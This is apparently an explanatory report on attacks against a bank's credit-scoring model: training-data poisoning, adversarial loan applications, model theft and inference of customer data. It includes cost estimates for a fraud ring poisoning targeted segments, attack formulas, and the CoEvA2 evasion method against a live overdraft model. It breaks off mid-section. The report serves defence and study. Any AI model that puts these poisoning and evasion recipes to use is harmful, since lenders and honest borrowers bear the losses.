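# Security threats to a bank's loan-approval AI: data poisoning, adversarial applications, model theft and inference of customer data

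## The loan-approval model and four ways to attack it

A credit model is a program that uses a loan application to estimate the probability that the borrower will default, or fail to repay. Lenders have scored applicants statistically for decades, and many now use machine learning, in which the program learns its scoring rule from records of past loans. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, reports that such systems increasingly make the primary decision, with little human intervention.

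Because the model's output determines who receives money, people have reasons to attack it. They can corrupt the records it is trained on (data poisoning), submit applications written to cause a wrong decision (adversarial applications), copy it by collecting its outputs (model theft), or use its outputs to work out private facts about customers (inference of customer data).

### From application form to repayment record

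The worked examples use an invented bank that receives 200,000 loan applications a year and approves 100,000 of them. Its credit model uses 20 features, or inputs, such as income or existing debt. The bank retrains the model every quarter.

An applicant asks the bank for a four-year loan of €10,000. On the form she states her job, the purpose of the loan, a monthly income of €3,000 and existing repayments of €900 a month. A credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, reports her open loans, her missed payments and how many times she has recently applied for credit. The bank adds its own records, such as how long she has held an account and how often she overdraws it.

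The applicant can change or misstate some of these features, called mutable features, such as income, loan purpose and loan term. She has little control over the features that the bureau and the bank supply. Some features also depend on one another. Her debt ratio, here 0.30, is her monthly repayments divided by her monthly income, so a form with a higher income but the same repayments and ratio would be inconsistent. A rule like this, which every real application satisfies, is called a domain constraint.

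Suppose the model puts her probability of default at 11%, and the bank refuses applications above a threshold of 10%. Applications close to the threshold may go to a loan officer, who can ask for documents or overrule the result. If the refusal stands, the bank gives her reasons, as the law in many countries requires. It might use a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the decision, such as that she would have got the loan with an income of €3,400, and so a debt ratio of about 0.26. This helps an honest applicant who expects a pay rise, but a dishonest applicant can also use it to decide what income to claim.

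If the bank had approved her, it would have recorded whether she repaid or defaulted. That outcome is the label, which the model learns to predict. Labels arrive late, since a four-year loan can default in its third year. They also come only from approved loans, so the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Each quarter the bank makes about 25,000 new loans, which eventually enter the training data, and all of them go to applicants whom an earlier version of the model approved.

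Banks commonly judge a credit model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model with an AUC of 0.75 ranks three out of four such pairs correctly.

AUC, the invented bank's headline measure of model quality, is poor at revealing attacks because it averages over the whole loan book. Suppose that 5,000 of the bank's 100,000 loans default, and that fraudsters make 50 of those 5,000 look like the safest loans. The AUC falls only from 0.75 to about 0.743, but at €10,000 a loan the bank may have lost half a million euros.

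### The four attacks and who would carry them out

Data poisoning targets the repayment records used to train the model. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in guidance that Microsoft engineers use to triage security faults in AI, write that the attacker aims to contaminate the model during training so that its later predictions change. In their example, a company trains on data from a trusted website without knowing that an attacker has broken into it. At a bank, an employee could relabel defaulted loans as repaid. A fraud ring could poison the model without access to a database, by taking out small loans that share an unusual combination of features and repaying every one. After retraining, the model would rate applications with that combination as safe, and the ring would apply for large loans.

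An adversarial application attacks the model through the loan application form. The attacker chooses the form's contents so that the model approves a loan it should refuse. Security researchers call the general technique evasion. The attacker leaves the model unchanged, but finds a case where its estimate is wrong and writes an application to match.

An attacker can steal the model through its answers, by submitting many inputs, called queries, and training a copy on the replies. A query need not be a full application. Many lenders run eligibility checkers that tell visitors whether approval is likely, and brokers may have a direct connection to the bank's system. Marshall and colleagues point out that a thief can also use the copy to prepare other attacks offline. A fraud ring with a good copy could test ten thousand versions of an application on its own computer and send the bank only the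 one that works.

Inference of customer data uses the same answers to learn about the people in the training records. Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. At the invented bank, only approved loans have labels, so an attacker who learns that someone is in the data also learns that they borrowed there. Attribute inference means working out an unknown fact about someone, such as their income, from the model's behaviour and facts already known.

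The attackers differ a good deal in what they can reach:

| Attacker | Likely attack | What they see and change | What they gain | What the bank or its customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Adversarial application | See their own form, the decision and the reasons; change stated income, purpose or loan term | A loan the model should refuse | The unpaid balance |
| Fraud ring | Adversarial applications, data poisoning | See decisions on many members' applications; change the forms and choose which loans to repay | Many loans, with no intention of repaying the large ones | Repeated losses, then stricter treatment of honest applicants who resemble the ring |
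| Broker | Adversarial applications, model theft | See decisions on hundreds of clients; change clients' forms | Commission on each approval | Bad loans for the bank; debts that clients cannot carry |
| Insider | Data poisoning | See features, records and perhaps the model; change labels | A bribe, revenge, or a loan for a friend | A model that misjudges borrowers, including wrongful refusals |
| Data supplier, or someone who has hacked one | Data poisoning | See and change the records on sale, but not the model | Influence over every lender that buys the data | Wrong scores for people who never dealt with the attacker |
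| Competitor | Model theft | See answers from a checker or partner connection; change only the queries | The bank's knowledge of risk without the years of lending behind it | The bank's investment in its model |
| Holder of a partial customer record, such as a debt collector | Inference of customer data | See model answers and some facts about a person; change only the queries | A missing fact, or proof that the person is a borrower | Customers' privacy |

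The columns on what attackers see and change are important because the difficulty of an attack depends mostly on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box knowledge has the model's internals, including its numerical weights, and can calculate which change to an application will lower the risk score fastest. An attacker with black-box knowledge sees only inputs and answers and has to proceed by trial and error. Grey-box knowledge is anything in between, such as knowing the 20 features and the type of model but not its weights. An insider on the modelling team is a white-box attacker, an experienced broker is probably a grey-box one, and a first-time applicant is a black-box attacker with a single query.

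MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes a similar range of access in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The range includes full knowledge of a model's internals, at one end, and indirect access through a product or service that uses the model, which is all that almost everyone who deals with a bank has.

### What does not count

Breaking into the bank's servers and downloading the model is an ordinary intrusion, which the bank defends against with passwords, encryption and software updates, as it would to protect its payroll. The four attacks mostly require no break-in. Zeng and colleagues note that adversaries in finance often work through legitimate channels and exploit the way a model learns and predicts, rather than a bug in the software. An insider who edits training labels is harder to classify. The edits are an abuse of computer access,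 and access control is a large part of the defense, but they harm borrowers only when the bank retrains the model.

Identity fraud differs from attacks on the model. If a criminal applies in the name of a stranger with a spotless record, the model scores that record correctly, but the bank is mistaken about who is applying. MITRE catalogues attacks on AI in *ATLAS* and fraud in a separate Fight Fraud Framework, which Cunningham (2026) describes as a model of the tactics and techniques of fraud actors.

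There is no sharp line between lying on a loan application and attacking the model, but a workable test is whether the applicant chose the contents for their effect on the model. Someone who adds €400 to her income because more income sounds better is a borderline case. A fraud ring that has learned from fifty applications that "home improvement" over 36 months scores better than "debt consolidation" over 48, and fills in its forms accordingly, is clearly attacking the model.

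### How well the research matches practice

Most knowledge of these attacks comes from academic experiments, which have to assume what an attacker can access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) checked those assumptions against working systems. Between April and July 2023, they used an anonymous 43-question survey to ask people who build or run AI systems what outsiders could access among the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. They recruited respondents through social media, professional Slack groups and direct messages, and received 271 responses, 201 of them complete. About half of the respondents had models in production.

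In most cases, third parties could either send queries and see the results (32.8%) or access nothing at all (25.1%). Outsiders could not access the model's internals in 75.5% of cases, and the internals were publicly available in 7.7%. As a result, only 4.1% of respondents described a system open to white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. The conditions for model theft held in 35.3% of cases and those for membership inference in 37.3%.

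The survey concludes that all the attacks studied are possible in practice, but that researchers tend to overestimate what attackers can do. In the review used for comparison, eight of eleven papers on black-box evasion described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported that their systems allowed a number in that range. For model theft, the number needed was between 100 and 100,000 in 25 of 40 papers. Real systems mostly allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

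A lender has to allow some queries to its model, since answering applications is its business. Formal applications allow very few, because each one needs an identity and usually leaves a trace at the credit bureau. An eligibility checker without a limit lets anyone submit as many queries as they like, and a hundred take an afternoon. For at least two of the four threats, the bank's exposure therefore depends heavily on whether it offers an unlimited checker, which its marketing department may have decided.

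Training data was inaccessible to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and openly accessible in 6.6%. In another review, thirteen of the sixteen poisoning papers altered 10% to 30% of the training data, which is realistic for few deployed systems. At the invented bank, a tenth of one quarter's new loans would be 2,500 loans, or less than 1% of the records if the bank trains on three years of lending. A fraud ring of ordinary size could not poison data at the scale most of those papers assume, although an insider with write access could.

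However, the survey's questions overlook that borrowers shape a lender's training data by borrowing and repaying. Grosse and colleagues asked whether third parties could access the training data and how much of it came from public sources such as the internet. A bank could truthfully answer "not accessible" and "none", even though every line of its data describes an outsider's behaviour. The survey therefore probably understates how far outsiders can influence a credit model's training data, if only by small amounts.

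The survey has other limits. Only 4.8% of respondents worked in finance and insurance, about 13 people, so the percentages describe AI systems in general, not those at banks. The answers are self-reported and cover only the channels that respondents knew about, and the authors say the real exposure may be higher. They also found no statistical link in this sample between how much respondents knew about AI security and how much access their systems gave.

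Over half of the survey's respondents worked with data that had between 10 and 1,000 features, and a common pattern was 10 to 100 features with more than 100,000 records. Loan books have similar dimensions, and according to the survey, researchers have not yet studied such data in depth.

### How often it happens

Few actual attacks have been recorded. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 17.3% reported that they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Only five of their descriptions concerned attacks on machine learning. The others were vague, or described data breaches and familiar security problems such as hijacked computing power.

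Three of the five were evasion attacks. In one, job seekers tuned their applications to a recruitment system, which is quite close to what a loan applicant might do. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two were poisoning. In one of these, a partner firm's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job. A bank that outsources its data work could face the same problem.

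None of the five descriptions identifies a lender. Zeng and colleagues list attacks relevant to credit models, including gradually shifting a decision boundary through repeated retraining and using hidden triggers to affect credit approval, but researchers devised these attacks. The closest thing to a real case is an experiment on a working system at the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas.

This literature contains no confirmed attack of any of the four kinds on a lender's credit model. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because the two practitioner surveys together reached only about 20 people in finance, and a full search of the public incident databases might turn up a case.

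A bank might also fail to notice an attack. A successful adversarial application shows up as an unpaid loan, and banks have thousands of those. If the invented bank's 100,000 borrowers each defaulted independently with a probability of 5%, the yearly number of defaults would vary by about 69 either way through chance alone (one standard deviation). Real defaults vary much more, because recessions hit many borrowers at once. Fifty fraudulent loans would not stand out against that variation. They also surface months or years after the application, when the bank may have retrained the model several times. Model theft and inference leave no bad loans, only queries that look like those of ordinary customers.

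Many practitioners also do not know what to look for. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attack types, although almost two thirds rated security as important. These figures are old, and awareness has probably improved since.

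A bank that did notice an attack might well not report it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, could gather only 32 AI security incidents, even after adding new cases to those already reported. They complain that published accounts leave out crucial information about the company and its system. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, know of no established procedure for reporting such incidents. A later version of their paper compares nine databases as of July 2026. The largest has more than 16,600 entries, but few of the databases cover attacks on AI specifically, and most draw on press coverage instead of reports from the victims, so they miss attacks that a bank settles internally.

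Bieringer and colleagues have proposed a common reporting form, and the European standards body ETSI has taken it as the basis for a standard. According to early feedback, some fields call for information that the reporter does not have or would rather not share outside the company. One field is for the attacker's intent, but a bank looking at an unpaid loan often cannot tell whether there was an attacker.

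## Data poisoning: experiments on Lending Club loans

A fraud ring can poison a bank's training data with loans that it repays in full, so the attack may leave no unpaid loan for the bank to investigate.

### A problem on two levels

Researchers treat poisoning as two nested problems. The bank trains on whatever records it has and settles on the model that fits them with the smallest error. The attacker picks the records to add or alter, knowing that the bank will train on the result. Let D be the honest records, P the poisoned ones and θ the model's weights:

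- The bank chooses θ to minimise the error on D and P together.
- The attacker chooses P to maximise the damage done by the θ that the bank will then choose.

Each time the attacker changes a poisoned record, the bank's best-fitting model changes too, so the attacker can judge the record only by working out the effect of retraining.

Attackers poison data with different aims. A vengeful employee might want to make the model wrong about everyone, which security researchers call an availability attack. A fraud ring wants an integrity attack, which makes the model wrong about one chosen group of applicants but leaves it right about everyone else, since the bank would soon withdraw a model that misjudged the whole loan book.

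Attackers also differ in what they can alter. An employee who marks a defaulted loan as repaid changes a label, while a data supplier who deletes missed payments from borrowers' files changes features. A ring that takes out loans and repays them adds new records. It controls the labels by repaying, and it chooses some of the features when it fills in the application form.

### Poisoning a model of interest rates

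*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. One of its three datasets came from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform whose loan records researchers also use to test adversarial applications. The models predicted each loan's interest rate, which is a reasonable stand-in for a credit score because riskier borrowers generally pay higher rates. However, the rate reflects a lender's judgement, not whether the borrower repaid.

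The researchers drew 1,400 loans from the full file of 887,383, used a third of them for training, and averaged their results over five runs. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 4% to 20%, so the smallest attack involved about 20 records.

The main attack starts from copies of real loans with the interest rate flipped towards the opposite end of the scale, so a low rate becomes a high one. The attacker trains a model on the clean and poisoned records together. For each poisoned record, the attacker calculates which small change to its features and rate would most increase the model's error on a separate set of clean loans, makes that change, and retrains the model. The attacker repeats these steps until the error stops rising, which took 160 seconds on average for one type of model on the loan data.

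The researchers scaled interest rates from 0 to 1 and measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual rates. The table gives the results for LASSO, a common form of linear regression that drops weak features. For comparison, they adapted an older attack from work on classification.

| Poisoned share of training data | Error under the older attack | Error under the strongest optimised attack |
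|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| 16% | 0.027 | 0.0338 |
| 20% | 0.027 | 0.0376 |

An error of 0.0376 means the model typically misses by about 19% of the range between the lowest and highest rates. Under the older attack, the figure is about 16%. These effects are modest for such large shares of poison. Jagielski and colleagues also report an error 155.7 times that of the clean model, but this is the largest increase across all their models and datasets. The attacks did less on the loan data because interest rates are not linearly related to the features and the clean model's error was already high.

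A cruder attack needs much less information. The attacker generates random records with the same averages and correlations as the honest data, pushes every feature to its minimum or maximum, and labels each record with the opposite extreme from the model's prediction. On the loan data this took about a hundredth of a second, and against LASSO it beat the best optimised attack by 11%.

Keeping the training data secret gave little protection. When the researchers designed the poisoning data using a substitute set of loans, the error ranged from 1% lower to 11% higher than with the real training set. A fraud ring could therefore design its attack using public loan records. For the optimised version of the attack, it would still need to know which features the bank uses and how the bank trains its model.

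Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested an attack that requires no knowledge of the model, only a smaller dataset of the same kind. The attacker takes the records in that dataset whose labels are nearest one end of the scale, keeps their features, and moves the labels to the other end. Adding 4% poisoned records to the training data doubled the mean squared error of most models, on average over 26 datasets that included the Lending Club loans.

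The type of model also matters. Müller and colleagues found that the crude attack with extreme features hardly affected a neural network, whose error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055 with 10% poison. A flexible model can fit records far from the rest of the data without changing its predictions for ordinary borrowers. Flipping labels worked better because the flipped labels directly contradict the unpoisoned records.

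### TRIM and the problem of guessing the poisoned share

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, based on the assumption that poisoned records fit poorly with the clean majority. TRIM trains a model on a random subset of the records, then measures how far every record lies from the model's prediction. It keeps the closest records, retrains on those, and repeats until the error stops changing. In their tests on LASSO and ridge regression, another common linear method, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's.

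TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee, provided it finds the best possible selection of records. With one poisoned record for every five honest ones, an ordinary linear model trained on that selection has an error no more than 1.25 times the clean model's error on at least 80% of the honest records. TRIM does not always find the best selection, although it came close in these experiments.

Each of three older defences sometimes left the model with a larger error than no defence at all. Huber regression gives less weight to records with large errors, RANSAC looks for a random subset whose fitted model matches most of the data, and RONI discards records that make the model worse on a check sample. Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to poisoned records that resemble the honest data too closely for methods designed to catch outliers.

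The researchers got TRIM's results by giving it the exact number of poisoned records, which no bank would know. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4% of the records in three datasets, including the loans, and ran TRIM with guesses of that share from 0% to 10%. Guesses that were too low left poisoned records in the data, while guesses that were too high removed honest records and also raised the error, because the remaining records no longer represented the full range of cases.

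Their remedy, iTrim, tries a series of guesses for the share of poisoned records and measures the error on the records that remain after each removal. The error falls steeply while poisoned records remain and then levels off, and iTrim stops at this bend. Over the 26 datasets, it consistently beat TRIM when both started from a deliberately high guess of 14%, and it took 1.6 minutes on average. However, the bend appears only if the poisoned records have much larger errors than honest ones.

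### Poisoned records that look ordinary

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack to avoid large errors. Their attacker maximises

w × damage − (1 − w) × risk of detection,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. The risk term is lowest when a record lies about one typical error above or below the clean model's prediction, where many honest loans lie as well. At w = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at w = 0.1 almost only about staying hidden.

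The researchers trained models on 3,361 Lending Club loans, raised the poisoned share in steps from zero to 45%, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Stealthier records did less damage to an undefended model. But against stealthy records, at w = 0.1, most of the defences tested left the model with larger errors than no defence at all. The defences included TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for records with an unusually strong influence on training. They did worse overall on neural networks than on linear models.

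Some defences also worked poorly against an attacker who made no attempt to hide, and helped only while the poisoned share was below about 15%. Huber regression worked well in experiments by Müller and colleagues, but their flipped labels are easy to spot, so the result is probably weak evidence of how it would perform against a careful attacker.

The 2026 experiment put the defences at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the attacker knew the training data, the features and the model, but not the defence in use. Second, because the tests poisoned up to 45% of the records, the researchers set the defences to reject 40% of all records. If only 10% are poisoned, that setting discards clean records making up at least 30% of the data, so some of the harm at low poisoning levels may come from the setting rather than the attack.

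One fairly successful defence, DUTI, uses a small sample of records known to be clean to find the training records that most worsen predictions on that sample. For the loans, 101 trusted records were enough, about 3% of the size of the training set. DUTI did well on most of the datasets but poorly on Boston house prices. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose their own filter, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects records that lie too far from the prediction. It beat most other defences once the poisoned share exceeded 20% to 30%, which would be extraordinarily high for a bank's loan data.

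### From interest rates to repayment

Default is a yes-or-no outcome, unlike an interest rate, and credit scoring has long used logistic regression to predict it. The method turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied an attacker who adds a fixed number of records with predetermined labels and chooses only their features. A ring of borrowers that intends to repay every loan is in much the same position, because its loans will all be labelled as repaid and it can choose only what its applications say.

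Attacks of this kind reduced the model's predictive performance on most of the eight datasets. The researchers found the attacks by local search, which improves the poisoned records step by step and may miss a stronger attack. Even with their improved mathematics, it was difficult to prove that no stronger attack existed, so a bank using logistic regression cannot easily calculate the worst damage an attack could do. The researchers assumed that the attacker can set every feature, but a fraud ring cannot choose its members' credit histories.

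Filters such as TRIM could seriously harm a model that predicts defaults. When the invented bank approved the loans in its training data, it estimated a default probability below 10% for nearly all of them, so defaults fit the model much worse than repaid loans do. If the bank trains on three years of lending, which is 300,000 loans with 15,000 defaults, and sets TRIM to discard the worst-fitting 2%, all 6,000 discarded records would probably be defaults, and the ring's repaid loans would stay in the data. The default rate in the remaining data would be about 3.1% instead of 5%, and the model would underestimate risk for all kinds of applicants.

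Poisoning can also make a model unfair. Zeng and colleagues list biased decisions among the effects researchers have produced under realistic financial constraints. In the two-level problem, the attacker only has to change the measure of damage, for example to the gap in approval rates between two groups.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 of the invented bank's past borrowers live in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, and 60 of them defaulted. An employee relabels 50 of the repaid loans as defaults. The district's recorded default rate rises from 6% to 11%, above the bank's threshold of 10%, and a model that uses location could begin to refuse typical residents. The bank's overall recorded default rate rises only from 5% to 5.02%. The bank would also be slow to correct the error, because it gets no repayment records from applicants it refuses.

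Jagielski et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. measured only general damage, so their experiments don't show how easily an attacker could help a fraud ring or harm a minority by poisoning a model of Lending Club loans. Carnerero-Cano et al. note that targeted attacks on linear models also change predictions for people outside the target, which would make the attacks easier to notice. An attack on a more flexible model can confine the change to a smaller group.

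### Who could do this to a bank

An outsider who cannot edit the bank's records can add to them only by borrowing, because only approved loans receive labels. To contribute 2% of the invented bank's yearly approvals, a fraud ring would need to get about 2,000 loans approved and repay them all.

The ring could afford the interest, which is about €44 on a one-year loan of €1,000 at 8%, or €88,000 for all 2,000 loans. By comparison, it could take half a million euros with fifty loans of €10,000. Finding borrowers would be harder, because even at two loans each, the ring needs 1,000 members or stolen identities with records good enough for approval. The 2,000 loans would poison less than 1% of a three-year training set. Reaching 4%, the lowest share that Jagielski and colleagues tested, would take more than 12,000 loans.

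Helping one narrow group takes far fewer loans. Suppose 100 past borrowers share an unusual combination of job and loan purpose, and nine of them defaulted. If the ring adds 200 loans with the same combination and repays them all, the recorded default rate falls from 9% to 3%. An applicant whose other features double the risk, such as a request for a much larger loan, would then score 6% instead of 18%, and the bank would approve the application. The ring would pay about €8,800 in interest on the 200 loans.

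This example assumes that the model closely follows the records of a very small group. Modelers usually limit this because patterns in small groups are often due to chance, and the ring would then need more loans. It would also have to wait for its repayments to become training labels and for the bank to retrain the model. Still, targeted poisoning seems to be the only kind that makes financial sense for an outsider.

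Insiders avoid these costs. An employee with write access can change 2,000 labels in an afternoon, including those of loans that other people took out years ago. A data supplier can similarly alter features, and may supply the same feature for every borrower. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify the high share of poisoned data in their experiments by arguing that one flaw in a common type of sensor can corrupt many records at little extra cost. A bank that buys all its income data from one company has a comparable weakness.

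Even a minor data supplier could make a model less accurate. Müller and colleagues examined a dataset that 59 contributors had assembled to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The average contributor had supplied 1.7% of the records. Adding 2% poisoned records raised prediction error by a median of 29% across seven models.

### Monitoring the data

Insiders and suppliers can poison data most easily, so the first controls concern who changes records and how. A provenance record lists where each value came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. Change control requires a second person to approve any edit to past data. With both, the bank could see that one employee had changed 50 labels in a single district, and could restore the originals.

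The bank can also check its labels against a separate system. A loan marked as repaid should have matching payments in the accounts, and the bank can run this comparison automatically on every loan. Spot checks are much weaker. If an insider has altered 300 of the 300,000 records, a random audit of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing all of them. Neither method catches a fraud ring, because the ring's payments are real.

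To look for a ring, the bank has to examine the pattern of its new loans. Credit modelers commonly use the population stability index, which compares how two sets of records are spread over bands, such as ranges of income or of the model's score. For each band, the modeler calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the results. Identical distributions give zero, and an index of 0.1 is the customary level for an alert.

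Suppose the old data fall into ten equal bands, and 2% of the rows in the new data are poisoned and all land in one band. The clean 98% are still spread evenly across the ten bands.

| Band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The band with the poisoned rows | 10% | 11.8% | 0.0030 |
| Each of the other nine | 10% | 9.8% | 0.00004 |
| All ten together | 100% | 100% | 0.0033 |

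The total of about 0.003 is one-thirtieth of the alert level of 0.1. To reach that level in this way, the poisoned rows would have to make up about an eighth of the new data, or some 3,100 of the 25,000 loans the invented bank makes in a quarter.

Counting loans by segment is far more sensitive than the index. In one quarter, 2% of the new data is 500 rows. If the ring aims them all at a segment that normally holds 1% of applicants, and approvals follow the same pattern, the bank would expect about 250 loans there and find 745, roughly three times as many. Chance alone would move that count by about 16 either way. Even with only two bands, the segment and everyone else, the index would be 0.022, which is too low to raise an alert.

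The bank does not know in advance which segment to count, but it can count many. If it divides each of its 20 features into ten bands, there are 19,000 combinations of two bands from different features, which a computer can count in seconds. There are 1.14 million combinations of three, and the average one receives 25 loans a quarter. If the ring with 200 loans spread them over a year, it would add 50 a quarter, which would triple the count in an average combination of three.

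Many of these alarms would have innocent causes, such as an advertising campaign aimed at nurses. The bank can narrow them down by checking repayment. At a default rate of 5%, the chance that 200 independent loans would all be repaid is about 1 in 28,000. A well-informed ring could defeat this test by defaulting on a few loans.

As another check, the bank could verify a few thousand old loans by hand, store them where nobody can edit them, and test each retrained model on them before release. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 30 loans from a segment that makes up 1% of loans, too few to reveal a moderate error, so the bank should include more from small segments. It could also run a fixed set of past applications through the old and new models and examine those whose decision changes. This comparison needs no labels, so it can include applicants the bank refused.

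### What monitoring costs honest borrowers

This checking slows retraining. If investigating alarms takes a month of every quarter, the bank spends that month lending with the previous model. This hardly matters in a stable economy, but when wages or interest rates change quickly, the older model will refuse some people who have become safe borrowers and approve others who can no longer afford a loan.

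The bank could release the model on time by leaving out the suspicious records. In the example above, it would discard 745 loans to remove 500 poisoned ones, so a third of the discarded records would belong to honest customers. Those customers would keep their loans, but the model would learn nothing from their repayments, and similar applicants would not benefit from that evidence.

Outlier filters can do more lasting damage. Strict settings discard honest records even without an attack. In the experiments on BayesClean, the filter rejected records more than half a standard deviation from the prediction, which would exclude at least three in ten honest records if errors follow a bell curve. A filter that targets rare features instead of large errors avoids deleting defaults in bulk, but it removes people with unusual records, likely including recent immigrants with no local credit history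 and self-employed people with seasonal incomes.

At the invented bank, a filter that discards the most unusual 2% of the training data removes 6,000 loans. A group that makes up 1% of borrowers has only 3,000 loans in the data, so the filter could remove the group entirely. The model would then score its members using the records of people unlike them. If the bank rejected them as a result, it would gain no new repayment records from the group, and any borrowers it did approve might look like outliers again at the next retraining. The bank could avoid this by having staff review unusual records before deleting any. At ten minutes per record, reviewing all 6,000 would take about 1,000 hours.

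## Adversarial applications against a working bank system: BGL BNP Paribas

A dishonest applicant can look for an application that the finished model misclassifies, without tampering with the training data. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested this attack on a credit model in regular use at BGL BNP Paribas, a major bank in Luxembourg, with the bank's cooperation. The results describe the system as it was in 2020.

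The model evaluates overdraft requests. When a customer makes a payment larger than the account balance, the bank's payment software sends the model a request to lend the difference. If the model approves it, the payment goes through without human review. If the model rejects it, an employee reviews the request and can overrule the model. The bank chose this arrangement to save its staff work on safe requests.

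The model is a random forest of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to eight yes-or-no tests to a request's features, and the model combines the trees' votes. It uses 46 features from about a dozen sources, including the size of the payment, the balance and the customer's history. The system had handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. The bank trained the model on 275,000 of them and tested it on another 125,000. The model reached an AUC of 0.88 on the test requests and was correct on 80% of them.

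BGL could label refused requests as well as approved ones, by using the customer's later transactions to check whether they would have repaid. This let the researchers aim their main attack at the 19,274 test requests that the model had correctly refused.

### Why standard attacks failed

The researchers began with three existing attacks. The Papernot attack works through a decision tree and changes features until the tree's output changes. They repeated it on one tree after another until the forest's decision flipped. The other two, PGD and CW2, calculate which small changes to the features change a model's output the most. This requires an output that varies smoothly, but a forest's output changes in jumps, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked that network.

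| Attack | Decisions flipped | Flipped by a valid request | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2 | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

Every altered request broke at least one domain constraint. The invented bank's debt ratio shows how easily this happens. Suppose an attack raises the applicant's income from €3,000 to €3,050, lowers her debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.29, and leaves her repayments at €900. Both changes are tiny and make her look safer, but €900 divided by €3,050 is 0.295, so no real applicant could have these numbers. When one feature is an exact function of two others, changing the three independently will almost always break that relationship. The bank's software would probably calculate the ratio itself, so the attacker couldn't enter a different one.

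Modifying the Papernot attack hardly helped. The researchers stopped it from changing features the attacker couldn't control, kept each value within its permitted range and updated dependent features after each change. On 4,000 refused requests, the modified attack satisfied the constraints in 0.2% of cases and fooled the model in about 26%, but never did both for the same request.

High success rates in this field therefore mean little unless the researchers checked that the altered records were feasible. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data. Feasibility was a main concern in 23 of them, and only five dealt with finance. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still treats every feature as changeable and enforces no rules between features, and *Adversarial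 Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks do not fully encode what a real borrower could submit.

### The attack with constraints

Ghamizi and colleagues restated the problem to rule out impossible requests. Let x₀ be a request that the model correctly refuses, f(x) the model's decision on a request x, coded as 0 or 1, and φ the full list of domain constraints. The attacker looks for the x that minimises the distance ‖x − x₀‖ and meets three conditions:

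- f(x) = 1 − f(x₀), so the decision flips;
- x satisfies φ;
- xᵢ = (x₀)ᵢ for every feature i that the attacker cannot change.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the features, which are first rescaled so that euros and months are comparable. For the invented bank, φ would include the rule for the debt ratio, so an attacker who raises the stated income to €3,400 must also lower the ratio to 0.265.

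At BGL, an attacker could change 16 of the 46 features. The other 30 included information that the bank controls or accumulates over time, so an attacker's chances depend heavily on whose account they start from. The altered request also had to remain an overdraft, and the researchers counted an attack as relevant only if it obtained more than 1,000 currency units. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the features, so outsiders cannot judge how easily a customer could change those 16. This makes it hard to judge how dangerous the attack is.

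### How CoEvA2 searches

The researchers' method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidate solutions by repeated selection and recombination. It starts from one refused request and creates 40 versions of it, with random but permitted values for the 16 mutable features. It then gives each version a score, where lower is better:

score = 2p + d + 100/a + 1,000v

p is the model's estimated probability that the request belongs in the "refuse" class, d is the distance from the original request, a is the overdraft amount, and v is the average violation of the constraints. The researchers chose the four weights from the bank's requirements and experience.

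The large weight on v puts validity ahead of everything else. Suppose the invented bank has ten constraints, and a candidate states an income of €3,400 but keeps the old debt ratio of 0.30, which is now wrong by about 0.035. If the other nine constraints hold, the average violation is 0.0035, which adds 3.5 to the score (ignoring the rescaling of features). The term for the model's probability cannot exceed 2, so even a certain approval would not make up for the inconsistency.

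In each round, or generation, the algorithm does three things:

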